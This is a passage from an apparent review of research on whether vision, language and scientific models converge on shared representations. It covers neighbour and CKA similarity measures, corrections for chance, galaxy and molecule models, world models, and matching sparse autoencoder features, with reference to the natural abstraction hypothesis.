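The average is 0.7. The vision model's neighbours depend partly on scenery, which is why the wolf ends up next to the snowplough. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so choosing two at random would score 2/4 = 0.5 on average, and 0.7 is only 0.2 above chance. In general, the chance score is k/(n − 1) when choosing k neighbours for each of n items.

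In the real experiment, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions and set k to 10, which gives a chance score of about 0.01. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models had learned by classifying labelled photographs, by filling in hidden patches, by self-supervised learning without labels (DINOv2), or by matching images to captions (CLIP). For each pair of models, the researchers compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the best score.

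The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP models matched the language models most closely, as expected given that they had learned from captions, but the match weakened after further training on image classification alone. Language models that matched DINOv2 more closely also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

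The scores reached only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, so on average fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. This is about sixteen times the chance level. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference between the models.

### Why networks might converge

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect networks' representations to converge. First, each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks. Second, larger networks have more capacity. If some representation is the best one, two large networks are more likely to come close to it than two small ones, which may each get stuck with a different approximation. Third, deep networks have a bias towards simplicity. A very large network could fit its training data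 in countless ways, but deep networks tend to find simple fits even without an added penalty for complexity.

These pressures would narrow the range of representations, but they might leave several very different ones. The argument from capacity depends on there being a single best representation. The argument from simplicity has another weakness as support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because a bias that comes from how networks are built would make them resemble each other without making them resemble people.

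Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world, which consists of a sequence of discrete events. A sensor turns each event into an observation, such as an image or a sentence. A contrastive learner receives pairs of observations, some from nearby moments and some drawn independently, and learns to tell the two kinds apart. It assigns each observation a vector f and treats a large inner product as evidence that two observations came from nearby moments. The ideal value for that evidence is the log odds, so a perfectly trained learner satisfies

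⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + c

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together and c is a constant. The logarithm on the right is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If beaches and parasols appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, it equals log 8. Similarity inside the trained network is therefore a statistic of the data, apart from the constant.

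Suppose that each event produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that different events never produce the same image or the same sentence. Two images then occur together exactly as often as the events that produced them, and so do the two corresponding sentences. The pointwise mutual information is the same for the images and the sentences, so learners trained on each end up with the same kernel up to a constant.

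In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the event in this world is an exact natural latent because it determines both the image and the sentence and can be recovered from either. The derivation therefore assumes that an image and its caption contain the same information. Real captions leave out most of the picture, and no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", an example from Huh and colleagues. They suggest that two models will converge only to the extent that their inputs share information. In a small test, they used a language model to shorten detailed captions and found that the longer versions matched the images better.

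"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also tests the idea on colours. It maps which colours are similar based on how often they occur together in a set of small photographs. Language models' representations of colour words give nearly the same map, and both maps resemble human colour perception. Colour is a favourable case because it has only three dimensions and everyday words name its main regions.

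### Wide networks, deep networks and shuffled captions

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a stricter measure that uses the whole kernel. For each model, a researcher subtracts the row and column averages from the table of similarities. Treating each centred table as one long list of numbers, the researcher then takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA(K, L) = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ · ‖L̄‖)

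Here ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of ⟨K̄, K̄⟩. CKA is 1 when one centred table is a rescaled copy of the other. Two models can have all the same neighbourhoods and still score below 1, because CKA also depends on how far apart unrelated items are.

Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same type. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter exactly how dissimilar an orange is to Bill Gates. That argument is reasonable, but they chose a different measure after seeing the CKA result. The trend became clearer when they restricted a version of CKA to smaller and smaller neighbourhoods.

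Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that raw scores can also rise with model size when nothing is converging. One cause is that when two networks with many dimensions are tested on few items, some directions in one will correlate with some directions in the other by chance. For pure noise spread evenly over d dimensions, a rough calculation gives a CKA of d/(n + d). With n = 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would score 0.11 if they had 128 dimensions and 0.5 if they had 1,024. The effect is smaller for real activations, which vary along fewer effective directions, but the models in the original comparison had up to eight times as many dimensions as there were items. The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1) regardless of the networks' width.

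Depth also inflates scores, because researchers report the best match over all pairs of layers. Two networks with 24 layers each have 576 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 noisy scores will usually exceed the highest of 576.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images many times and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers, after each shuffle. This gives a threshold τ that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed. A raw score s from the unshuffled data becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, a raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

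They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 items. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. More capable models had more of the same neighbours, but not at the same distances, since a version of CKA that responds only to close items showed no alignment after correction. The pattern was similar for video and text, provided the video model was large enough.

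Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are near each other rather than on a common geometry. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since networks with the same geometry would also have the same neighbours. Shuffling captions rules out accidental matches, but not similarity that comes from overlapping training data or that untrained networks would already have.

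### From a thousand items to fifteen million

With only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very near. If the set contains only one other photograph of a car, both models will probably choose it as the nearest neighbour of a red hatchback. In a set of millions, the vision model may find another car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models' nearest neighbours still match in larger sets.

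They kept the original 1,024 items as queries and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, after removing near-duplicates. With DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million, and the score for a single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million here, but it means that more than 99 per cent of the neighbours differ.

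The score does not always collapse in larger collections, where two language models, or two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. Different networks can therefore match in fine detail when they receive the same type of input. The image–text score also held steady when Koepke and colleagues let k grow with the collection, keeping it at 1 per cent of the total. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 per cent. So the "local" neighbourhoods that passed the shuffled-caption test were fairly coarse, closer to "vehicles" than to "this kind of car".

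The link with capability also depended on scale. Among a million items, stronger language models no longer matched the vision model better on each item's ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1 per cent. Tests on 100,000 video clips and 100,000 sound recordings with captions gave similar results as the collections grew.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether newer language models continue the original trend. They ran the 1,024-item test on 55 models and compared the strongest new ones with a line fitted to the models from 2024. When they measured capability by tests of science, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, alignment had levelled off, and the line predicted it less accurately than guessing the new models' average (R² between −1.75 and −0.58). On the older measures, which mainly reflect how well a model predicts text, the trend partly continued (R² of 0.30 and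 0.49). Each comparison used a fixed vision model, so alignment might rise further with a better one, although it levelled off with all four sizes of DINOv2.

Another experiment dropped the assumption that each image has exactly one caption, using one dataset with eleven machine-written captions for each real image and another with twelve generated images for each text prompt. Adding more of these captions or images lowered the score, even when a match with any version of the right item counted. This is partly because, when a scene has twelve images and one caption, each image's nearest neighbours are mostly the other eleven images, while the caption's neighbours must describe other scenes. Koepke and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the score, and a version that adjusts the size of each neighbourhood stays stable.

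Short captions might also explain the mismatch between modalities, because a language model cannot represent details it was never given. In a test of this, a model wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection. Longer captions improved the match, but the gains stopped between 100 and 250 words. At that point, CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of its value between two vision models, while a measure that correlates the two models' rankings of all pairwise distances reached only 51 to 58 per cent. Most of the match came from the three main directions of variation, and adding finer ones lowered the rank correlation from 0.75 to 0.55. Vision and language models ordered this finer structure differently, although each model's ordering was consistent.

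Within a single class, the rank correlation between vision and language models was 77 to 85 per cent of the level for two vision models. That shortfall is smaller than the one for the whole collection, so the result fits less neatly with the idea that vision and language models share categories but not details. Even so, the experiments make it hard to maintain that the two kinds of model are approaching the same representation. Koepke and colleagues compare them to animals with overlapping perceptual worlds, such as the tick, which senses warmth, and the bat, which hears echoes.

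### Two replies from autumn 2026

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure that ignores distances with global measures that depend on them. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues point out that these measures differ both in whether they are local or global and in whether they depend on distances. They add a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n items with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links that appear in both models' trees.

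On the same 204 pairs of models, this score survived the shuffled-caption correction and generally rose with model size, much as the neighbour score did. You et al. then also required shared links to have similar lengths. They weighted each link by exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ), where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ (not the threshold above) sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1, and almost zero for τ = 0.01.

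At those three settings the neighbour score kept 86, 39 and 6 per cent of its value, and the tree score kept 83, 35 and 5.5 per cent. A stricter test always lowers the score, and a uniform 10 per cent mismatch would produce roughly the middle figures, so the lengths of shared links do not differ wildly between models. The scores also rose less steeply with model size as the test got stricter, which is better evidence of weak convergence on distances than the drop in scores. On this account, models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

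However, the tree score may capture little about global structure. Across the 204 pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain this correlation in *From Plato to Aristotle*. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise adding that link and removing a longer one would shorten the tree. In the vision–language pairs they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links the two trees shared. The other links matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they matched more in larger models. Evidence for global convergence would have to come from those other links.

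Shi and colleagues arrange the competing measures in a lattice, ordered by strength. Two models with the same distances must also rank those distances in the same order, and models with the same ranking must have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. The reverse implications do not hold. Much of the disagreement between the studies arises because they tested different levels of the lattice. The idealised learners described in 2024 would match on every distance, which is the top level, while the evidence for real models concerned neighbours, which are near the bottom.

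Their most damaging result concerns the shuffled-caption correction for CKA. The chance level of CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions along which its activations vary, which differs greatly between layers. When a researcher searches all layers for the best score, the layer with the highest chance level largely sets the threshold, even if the best real match is in another layer. For example, if a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40, the raw score rises with size but the corrected score falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

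Shi and colleagues found this effect in three of four families of language models. They measured the trend by the rank correlation between score and model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The strong reversal for LLaMA-1 is a reason to distrust the corrected trend, since we would not expect a correction that only removed noise to make larger models look steadily less similar. The corrected trend kept its sign in all four families when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of each network. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

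Their results are fragile too. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Correcting every pair of layers before choosing the best one also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, although the researchers had predicted that it would not. With a simpler way of normalising the activations, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer changed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score. One graph of alignment against model size is therefore weak evidence, since such a small technical choice can reverse even the neighbour trend at a given layer.

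Shi and colleagues also revisited the collapse of the score in larger collections. With k fixed, a larger collection brings the tenth neighbour closer, so the score measures matching at a finer scale. As the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, the median score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 with k fixed, but it was nearly stable when k grew in proportion. Shi and colleagues present this as at least a partial explanation of the collapse. It is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' claim that the match is coarse. Matching at a fine scale is possible, since scores hardly declined over the same range for pairs of language models that differed only in their random starting point.

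Shi and colleagues proved that, in a simple model of contrastive learning, learners with two different standard objectives rank all distances in the same order given enough data, but disagree about their sizes. In a simulation with eight test inputs, the orders never matched exactly with up to about 270 million training examples, and matched in 94 of 96 cases with about 17 billion. But an order-preserving stretch of this kind does not explain the mismatch in distances between real vision and language models. Allowing any such stretch accounted for about a tenth of one per cent more of the difference than a simple linear adjustment did.

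The studies agree that vision and language models share far more neighbours than expected by chance when each neighbourhood contains about one in a hundred items. They disagree on whether this counts as convergence and whether global similarity grows with capability. The evidence against a common fine structure is stronger than the evidence on either side about global trends, because it includes a direct comparison in which pairs of models of the same type pass a test that vision-language pairs fail.

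### What a similarity score says about meaning

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that even if better measurements found a near-perfect match between the models, this would not show that they represent one underlying reality. They draw on the disjunction problem, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised for theories of the mind. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs whenever the animal sees a dog, and also when it sees a horse in poor light. One could say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken, or that it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right. The correlation between the state and its causes fits both descriptions.

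CKA and the neighbour score both compare patterns of similarity between inputs, so they can show that two networks group inputs alike, but not what either network groups them by. Two networks may place the same photographs together because the photographs show dogs, because they show fur, or because people photograph dogs on lawns, and each score would be the same in all three cases.

Landau and Keren look for an answer in teleosemantics, a family of theories in which a state's content depends on its function. Classical versions derive this function from evolution, which networks lack, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise through learning. On his view, researchers have to examine how later parts of a network use a representation and how it contributes to success or failure at a task. Interpretability researchers already have reasons to do this, and steering is one way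 they do it.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) defends a weaker claim about alignment between modalities and raises a different objection. It argues that representations cannot converge to the 2024 paper's idealised world, because that world is a probability distribution over events and a distribution is not a representation. This objection seems easier to answer, because the networks in the 2024 derivation converge to a particular kernel, which a network can have. But the kernel describes how often pairs of events occur together, so "a shared model of reality" here means a shared table of co-occurrences, which is much less than the phrase suggests.

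Landau and Keren accept that the hypothesis has a modest reading, on which networks come to share statistical structure and nothing follows about the nature of reality. Supporters of natural abstractions could accept that reading for most purposes, since translating a concept does not require a theory of what is real. The disjunction problem is harder for them to dismiss, because someone who writes a goal in terms of a network's concept needs to know whether the concept is "dog" or "dog, or anything that looks like one in a photograph".

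### Using a neighbourhood match to find a concept

Networks may agree on which objects are close together because they share concepts. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that each object has a small set of attributes, and that every network represents the object as approximately a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute. The attributes are the same in every network, but the directions and weights differ. Objects with many attributes in common then lie close together in any good network, though the exact distances vary between networks. Bangachev et al. prove a version of this for networks with little noise and nearly perpendicular directions.

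To test it, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of many models. The sparse features often matched better across modalities than the original activations, as one would expect if the shared part consists of attributes. They also found that language models and text-embedding models match better on common words than on rare ones, presumably because models learn common words with less error. These tests compare whole sets of features through the similarities they induce, so they do not show that any single feature in one network corresponds to a single feature in another.

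A neighbourhood match is still useful for finding a named concept. If captions about sailing boats lie close together in a language model, and the two models match well in that region, the corresponding photographs probably lie close together in the vision model. A researcher can then train a probe using those photographs as labelled examples. Similarities to shared examples can sometimes even connect two networks without additional training. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which an encoder trained on English text worked this way with a decoder trained on French.

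However, the score does not identify a direction in activation space, a boundary between sailing boats and other boats, or the part of the network that uses the distinction. It is also an average over all items, so it can be good even when the representations don't match at all on the concept of interest.

A poor score does not prove that a concept is missing either. Suppose two networks both represent the animal in a photograph along one direction and the background along another. In the first, changing the animal moves the representation by two units and changing the background moves it by one. In the second, these numbers are swapped. The nearest neighbour of a dog on grass is then a dog on snow in the first network and a sheep on grass in the second. The networks share no nearest neighbour for that photograph, yet a probe could read "dog" perfectly from both.

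The coarseness of the match matters most for similar concepts. Doing what a user wants and doing what the user would approve of require the same behaviour in nearly every ordinary situation, and descriptions of the two will usually lie very close together. A test based on the nearest 1 per cent of items could give two networks the same score whether they represented both concepts or only one.

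## Models trained on scientific data and simulated worlds

Vision and language models might resemble each other because they model the same world, or because people produced all their training data. Shared designs and training methods could also contribute. Researchers can test these explanations with models trained on data about molecules, galaxies and simulated environments, which are far from the subjects of most photographs and captions.

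### The shared-data explanation

Sceptics conclude that convergence among current models is unsurprising and reveals little about learners with other data. People photograph what interests them, with cameras built to record the wavelengths that human eyes see, and they write about the same things using the categories of their language. If a vision model and a language model both learn a concept of cars, they may only have learned what people's photographs and descriptions of cars have in common. Large training sets also overlap, because most of them come from the internet, and the networks share a bias towards simple functions. A model trained only on quantum simulations might learn concepts with no counterpart in photographs of dogs and chairs.

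Both explanations predict that today's models will have many human-like concepts, but their predictions differ for future models. If the similarity comes from training on human data, it could disappear in systems that learn mainly from their own sensors or from simulated experience.

One reply is that the datasets have been too narrow. A network trained on all of photographs, satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would need concepts that suit all four. Sceptics answer that even this collection would contain only what human instruments record, at scales that people chose. They also doubt that one set of concepts suits every scale. Physicists can treat light as rays when its wavelength is much smaller than the objects around it, but ray optics predicts infinite brightness along the bright curves that sunlight makes at the bottom of a cup. To describe those curves, physicists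 need concepts found in neither ray theory nor ordinary wave theory.

Sceptics apply a similar argument to the gas in a sealed box. Its entropy depends on how finely an observer divides up the possible positions and velocities of the molecules, so two observers could assign it different entropies. This does little to weaken Wentworth's example, which relies on quantities that collisions cannot change, whichever divisions an observer chooses.

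A better reply is that the data are alike partly because they come from the same world. Photographs of dogs resemble each other mostly because dogs do, and the order of events in a video depends on what causes what. A photographer's choices determine which parts of the world the data cover, but they do not create all the structure in those parts. The useful test is therefore to measure how much two networks have in common when they share neither their data nor the human choices behind the data.

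### Fifty-nine models of matter

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang et al., 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including some general language models. Some models read a molecule as a string of characters in SMILES notation, where ethanol is CCO. Others take the 3D coordinates of every atom and predict the structure's total energy and the forces on each atom. The protein models read either an amino acid sequence or a folded structure. The researchers typically gave the models 50,000 structures from each of five collections and recorded the last hidden layer.

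Their main measure was the local version of CKA, with neighbourhoods of 25 items. They also used distance correlation, a global measure that compares all pairwise distances, and intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many variables are needed to describe a model's representations.

On small molecules, models that read strings matched each other more closely than they matched models that read coordinates. But the scores between the two groups were still higher than any Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models. Edamadaka and colleagues attribute these high scores to the choice of molecules, which are all near their lowest-energy shapes, so a list of bonds nearly determines the coordinates. Protein sequence models matched protein structure models almost twice as closely as the best pairs of string and coordinate models matched on small molecules.

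Intrinsic dimension was also similar across designs. It was about 5 for the small molecules, 8 for a set of stable crystals, and 10 for both a more varied set of crystals and a set of larger molecules. This is weaker evidence of convergence, because two models can each use ten dimensions without using the same ten.

On crystals, the models that predicted energy more accurately were also more similar to the best model, UMA Medium. Shared training data could explain part of this trend. UMA's training data include the collection that the test crystals came from, so other models trained on that collection would tend both to predict well and to resemble UMA. But the trend also appeared within families of models that had the same design and training set but different sizes, though some of these families had just three members. MACE-OFF, a model of small molecules, predicted their energies well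 but was unlike the other good models. It did worse than the best of them on a broader test, which suggests that its solution was specific to its training data.

For familiar crystals, the models' similarity depended more on training data than on design, as the shared-data explanation predicts. An eSEN model trained on the varied crystals was more similar to a model of another design trained on the same crystals than to an eSEN model trained on different ones.

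Training methods mattered too. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and some networks have this symmetry built in. One version of the Orb V3 model does not, but it was trained with a penalty for violating the symmetry, and it closely matched the networks that have it built in. A version trained without the penalty matched them only weakly, although the two versions also calculate forces differently. Engineers put the symmetry into these networks, even though it is also a fact about the world.

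### Agreement without understanding

The larger molecules were unfamiliar to most of the coordinate models, which had learned from crystals. To find out what the models still represented, Edamadaka and colleagues used information imbalance, which measures how well one model's neighbourhoods predict another's. For each of N items, a researcher finds the nearest neighbour in model f and looks up that neighbour's rank in model g, where rank 1 is the nearest. With r̄ as the average rank,

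Δ(f → g) ≈ 2r̄ / N

Among 1,000 items, an average rank of 50 gives an imbalance of 0.1, and random ranks, which average about 500, give an imbalance of 1. If the imbalance is near zero in both directions, the two models contain nearly the same information. If it is near zero only from the first model to the second, the first contains the second's information and more.

On familiar crystals, the weaker models' representations shared little information, as if each model had found its own partial solution. On the unfamiliar molecules, nearly all the models predicted badly, yet their representations contained nearly the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues describe this as a collapse onto a low-information representation. The models now clustered by design instead of by training data.

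A low imbalance shows that two models have the same information, but not how much. The main evidence that they share little is their large prediction errors. Some of that error may come from the labels, because chemists calculated the energies of the crystals and the molecules with different approximations. The intrinsic dimension of the representations was about the same for the larger molecules as for the varied crystals, so they did not collapse in the sense of using fewer dimensions.

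On the unfamiliar molecules, the models matched less well by local measures of similarity but better by global ones. Models can therefore score high on global similarity because they represent molecules in similarly uninformative ways.

The same quantum mechanics governs crystals and molecules, so a network that had learned its general principles should have performed better after the change. These networks seem instead to have learned summaries that work for crystals. The natural latent theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to variables that both models predict correctly. But a concept that fails on unfamiliar inputs is a poor choice for specifying a goal.

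### World models

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change after an action, so a planner can try out actions before taking them. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether world models of the same environment converge. They used five simulated environments, which were two navigation tasks (PointMaze and Wall), a block-pushing task, a rope and a pile of loose particles.

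In each world model, a frozen encoder turns camera frames into features, and a six-layer transformer (the predictor) learns to predict the next frame's features from earlier frames and actions. The encoders came from DINOv2, SigLIP (trained to match images with captions), MAE (trained to fill in hidden patches) and ResNet (an older convolutional design). Li and colleagues compared the predictors' hidden layers with those of a reference predictor, which used the smallest DINOv2 encoder and planned best overall.

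Over ten rounds of training, the neighbour score rose for SigLIP and MAE in most environments. It was high from the start for the larger DINOv2 models and stayed low for ResNet. Learning to predict seems to have created some of the match, although the encoders already resembled each other before training. The first round usually lowered the similarity between predictors, and later rounds often raised it again without generally making the predictors more like their own encoders. In runs of up to 50 rounds, the scores did not rise steadily.

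The ResNet encoder's design must have contributed to its low score independently of how well the whole system worked. ResNet was the weakest planner in most environments, but in PointMaze it succeeded 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models, which matched the reference much more closely.

Li and colleagues then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another. They trained only small adapter networks to connect the parts and measured how often the combined model planned successfully.

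| First three layers | Last three layers | Success in PointMaze | Success in Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 0.72 | 0.00 |

On their own, DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded every time in PointMaze, and MAE succeeded 88 per cent of the time. In Wall, DINOv2 succeeded 90 per cent of the time, SigLIP 86 per cent and MAE 56 per cent. Most of the combined models therefore kept much of their ability, but those that began with MAE failed almost completely in Wall. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to MAE's weaker planning there. That cannot be the whole explanation, because MAE's early layers carried enough information for its own later layers to succeed 56 per cent of the time, and some of that information was lost in the translation.

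The study also reports a "retention" score, which divides the combined model's success rate by the product of the two original models' rates. This score makes weak pairs look better than they are, so the raw success rates are a better guide. For example, if two models each succeed half the time and their combination succeeds a quarter of the time, retention is a perfect 1.

These experiments show that learning to predict the same environment can make networks more alike. They do not show whether the similarity comes from the environment itself or from the training data, because all the predictors had the same design and objective and learned from recordings of the same simulators.

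### Galaxies seen through different instruments

Astronomers often have several observations of the same galaxy and independent estimates of its physical properties. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) used these to test eleven families of models, only two of which were trained mainly on astronomical data. The models received images from two ground-based surveys and the James Webb Space Telescope, as well as spectra, which record how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. Probes read three properties from the image models: redshift (an indicator of distance), stellar mass, and the rate of star formation relative to mass.

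Borrell and colleagues revised their paper to use the shuffling correction of Gröger and colleagues. In this version, they found that models matched each other's neighbourhoods better when probes could read these properties from them more accurately. The rank correlation within families was about 0.7. CKA showed no such trend. Removing the probes' directions from 21 pairs of models lowered both similarity scores, but removing random directions did not.

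Image models that did better on the physical properties also matched the spectrum model better. Borrell and colleagues argue that physics must be responsible, because an image and a spectrum have almost no low-level statistics in common. The comparison is a good one, but the DINOv3 family is an exception to the trends. Similarity rose with size in 60 of 96 comparisons across all the models, but in only 9 of 27 for DINOv3, which the researchers left out of their later tests. Larger DINOv3 models had become more like the network that trained them and less like everything else.

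*Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues, 2026), a later study of 36 models, found that representations with similar neighbourhoods can fall far short of sharing a usable concept. The researchers detected matching neighbourhoods in all 139 of their comparisons between surveys. They then trained probes to predict redshift from a network's representations of one telescope's images, and applied them unchanged to the same network's representations of the other telescope's images.

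The probes' R² would be 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Within a survey, the mean R² was 0.50. Across surveys, R² was negative for all 31 models tested, with a median of −1.43, even though they all had matching neighbourhoods. So a probe can fail when only the telescope changes, with the same network and the same galaxies.

However, a negative R² does not prove that the redshift direction had disappeared. R² is one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true redshifts. A probe whose predictions were all exactly 1.56 standard deviations too high would rank every galaxy correctly but score 1 − 1.56², or −1.43. A simple recalibration would fix that error but not a change of direction, and both can produce the same R².

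Duraphe and colleagues also found that the match between the networks largely survived when they removed the effects of brightness, colour and redshift, so these properties do not explain most of it. Larger models did not match better once they accounted for width, design and survey, which weakens the case for convergence with scale.

In *Gestalt*, Smith and Sourav (2026) combined the representations of 22 frozen models, and the combined representation outperformed every individual model on 19 of 21 measures of galaxy properties and shapes. They had reasoned that each model gives a noisy view of a common structure, so combining models would cancel some of the noise. The same result could occur if the models had learned different, complementary things, which fits the finding that performance rose with the variety of model designs.

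### Separating the world from the data

The best evidence that the world shapes what models learn comes from pairs of models with different kinds of input, such as molecular strings and coordinates, protein sequences and structures, or galaxy images and spectra. The representations in these pairs match in ways that the habits of photographers and caption writers do not explain well. The molecular case also gives some support to the claim that natural abstractions include human concepts. Models trained on SMILES strings and models trained on coordinates group molecules in partly similar ways, even though the strings use the chemist's concept of a bond and the coordinates do not list bonds. But both inputs list the atoms, so the models may agree largely because both represent which elements a molecule contains.

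Scientific data reflect human choices too. Chemists decide which structures to simulate and which approximation to use. Telescopes miss faint galaxies, and Duraphe and colleagues describe how the atmosphere, optics, detector and later processing each alter the light that does arrive. Two datasets can therefore share a selection effect even when they come from different instruments. The strong effect of training data on the crystal models, and their failure on unfamiliar molecules, also support the shared-data explanation. Together, the studies make it unlikely that human photographs and text account for all convergence, but none varies the world independently of the data.

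A simulation could vary the physical laws, the sensors, the choice of data and the network design independently. Suppose discs move around a box, and each disc has a colour and a texture. In world A, discs of the same colour repel each other and texture has no effect. In world B, texture determines the force and colour has no effect. Researchers record both worlds with an overhead camera and with wall detectors that register colour and texture without producing a picture. One data collector favours runs in which the discs start out sorted by colour, and another favours runs in which they start sorted by texture. With two network designs, this gives 16 conditions. The researchers train several networks in each condition to predict the discs' motion, using different runs for each network.

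After training, all the networks receive the same still arrangements of discs, each through its own instrument. If the world causes the networks to converge, those from world A should match each other better than they match those from world B, whatever their instrument, collector and design. The networks from world A should also group arrangements by colour. If the data cause the convergence, similarity should depend on the instrument and the collector. Untrained networks and shuffled pairings would provide baselines. A further test with more discs than in training would show whether the networks still agree on unfamiliar inputs and, if so, whether they still predict correctly.

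Such a world would be simple enough to have an obvious best summary, so a positive result might not extend to messier domains. Chemists could run a partial version with real data. They could train one model on calculated energies for one set of molecules and another on measured spectra for a different set, then compare the two models on molecules neither had seen.

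## Matching single features across language models

To write a goal in terms of a network's concept of dogs, a researcher must know which part of the network represents that concept. Similarity scores cannot identify it, because rotating the activation space leaves them unchanged. If X is a table of activations with one row per input and R is a rotation, the similarities between inputs after rotation are XRRᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Retargeting the search requires a unit that people can find, read and overwrite. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, different networks should contain matching units.

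Researchers first looked for such units among neurons. In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues studied "convergent learning" by matching individual units between separately trained networks. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues, who studied small circuits of connected features in image networks, proposed that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks, which they called universality. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues used correlations between activations to study GPT-2 language models and reported "universal neurons". But single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so most later work compares features from sparse autoencoders.

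### Pairing two dictionaries

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared models from the Pythia, Gemma and Llama families using a five-step method.

1. Take a sparse autoencoder for one layer of each model. Each dictionary has between 16,384 and 65,536 features, and each feature has a direction in its model's activation space.
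2. Run the same text through both models and record how strongly every feature activates on every token (a word or part of a word). Pair each feature in one dictionary with the feature in the other whose activations correlate with it best. This works only if both models split text into the same tokens.
3. Discard doubtful pairs. Lan and colleagues removed features that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose five most activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases in which several features had the same partner.
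4. List the directions of the remaining features in matching order, and compare the two lists.
5. Repeat the comparison with random pairings to find out what score arises by chance.

The second step uses only activations and the fourth uses only directions, so a high score is not guaranteed. Features for "January" and "February" could each activate on the same words in both models but lie close together in one model and far apart in the other.

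Lan and colleagues used two measures for the fourth step. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each list to its main directions of variation, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the lists, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures the distances between all pairs of features within each model and correlates the two sets of distances. RSA is stricter because SVCCA can stretch one space to fit the other.

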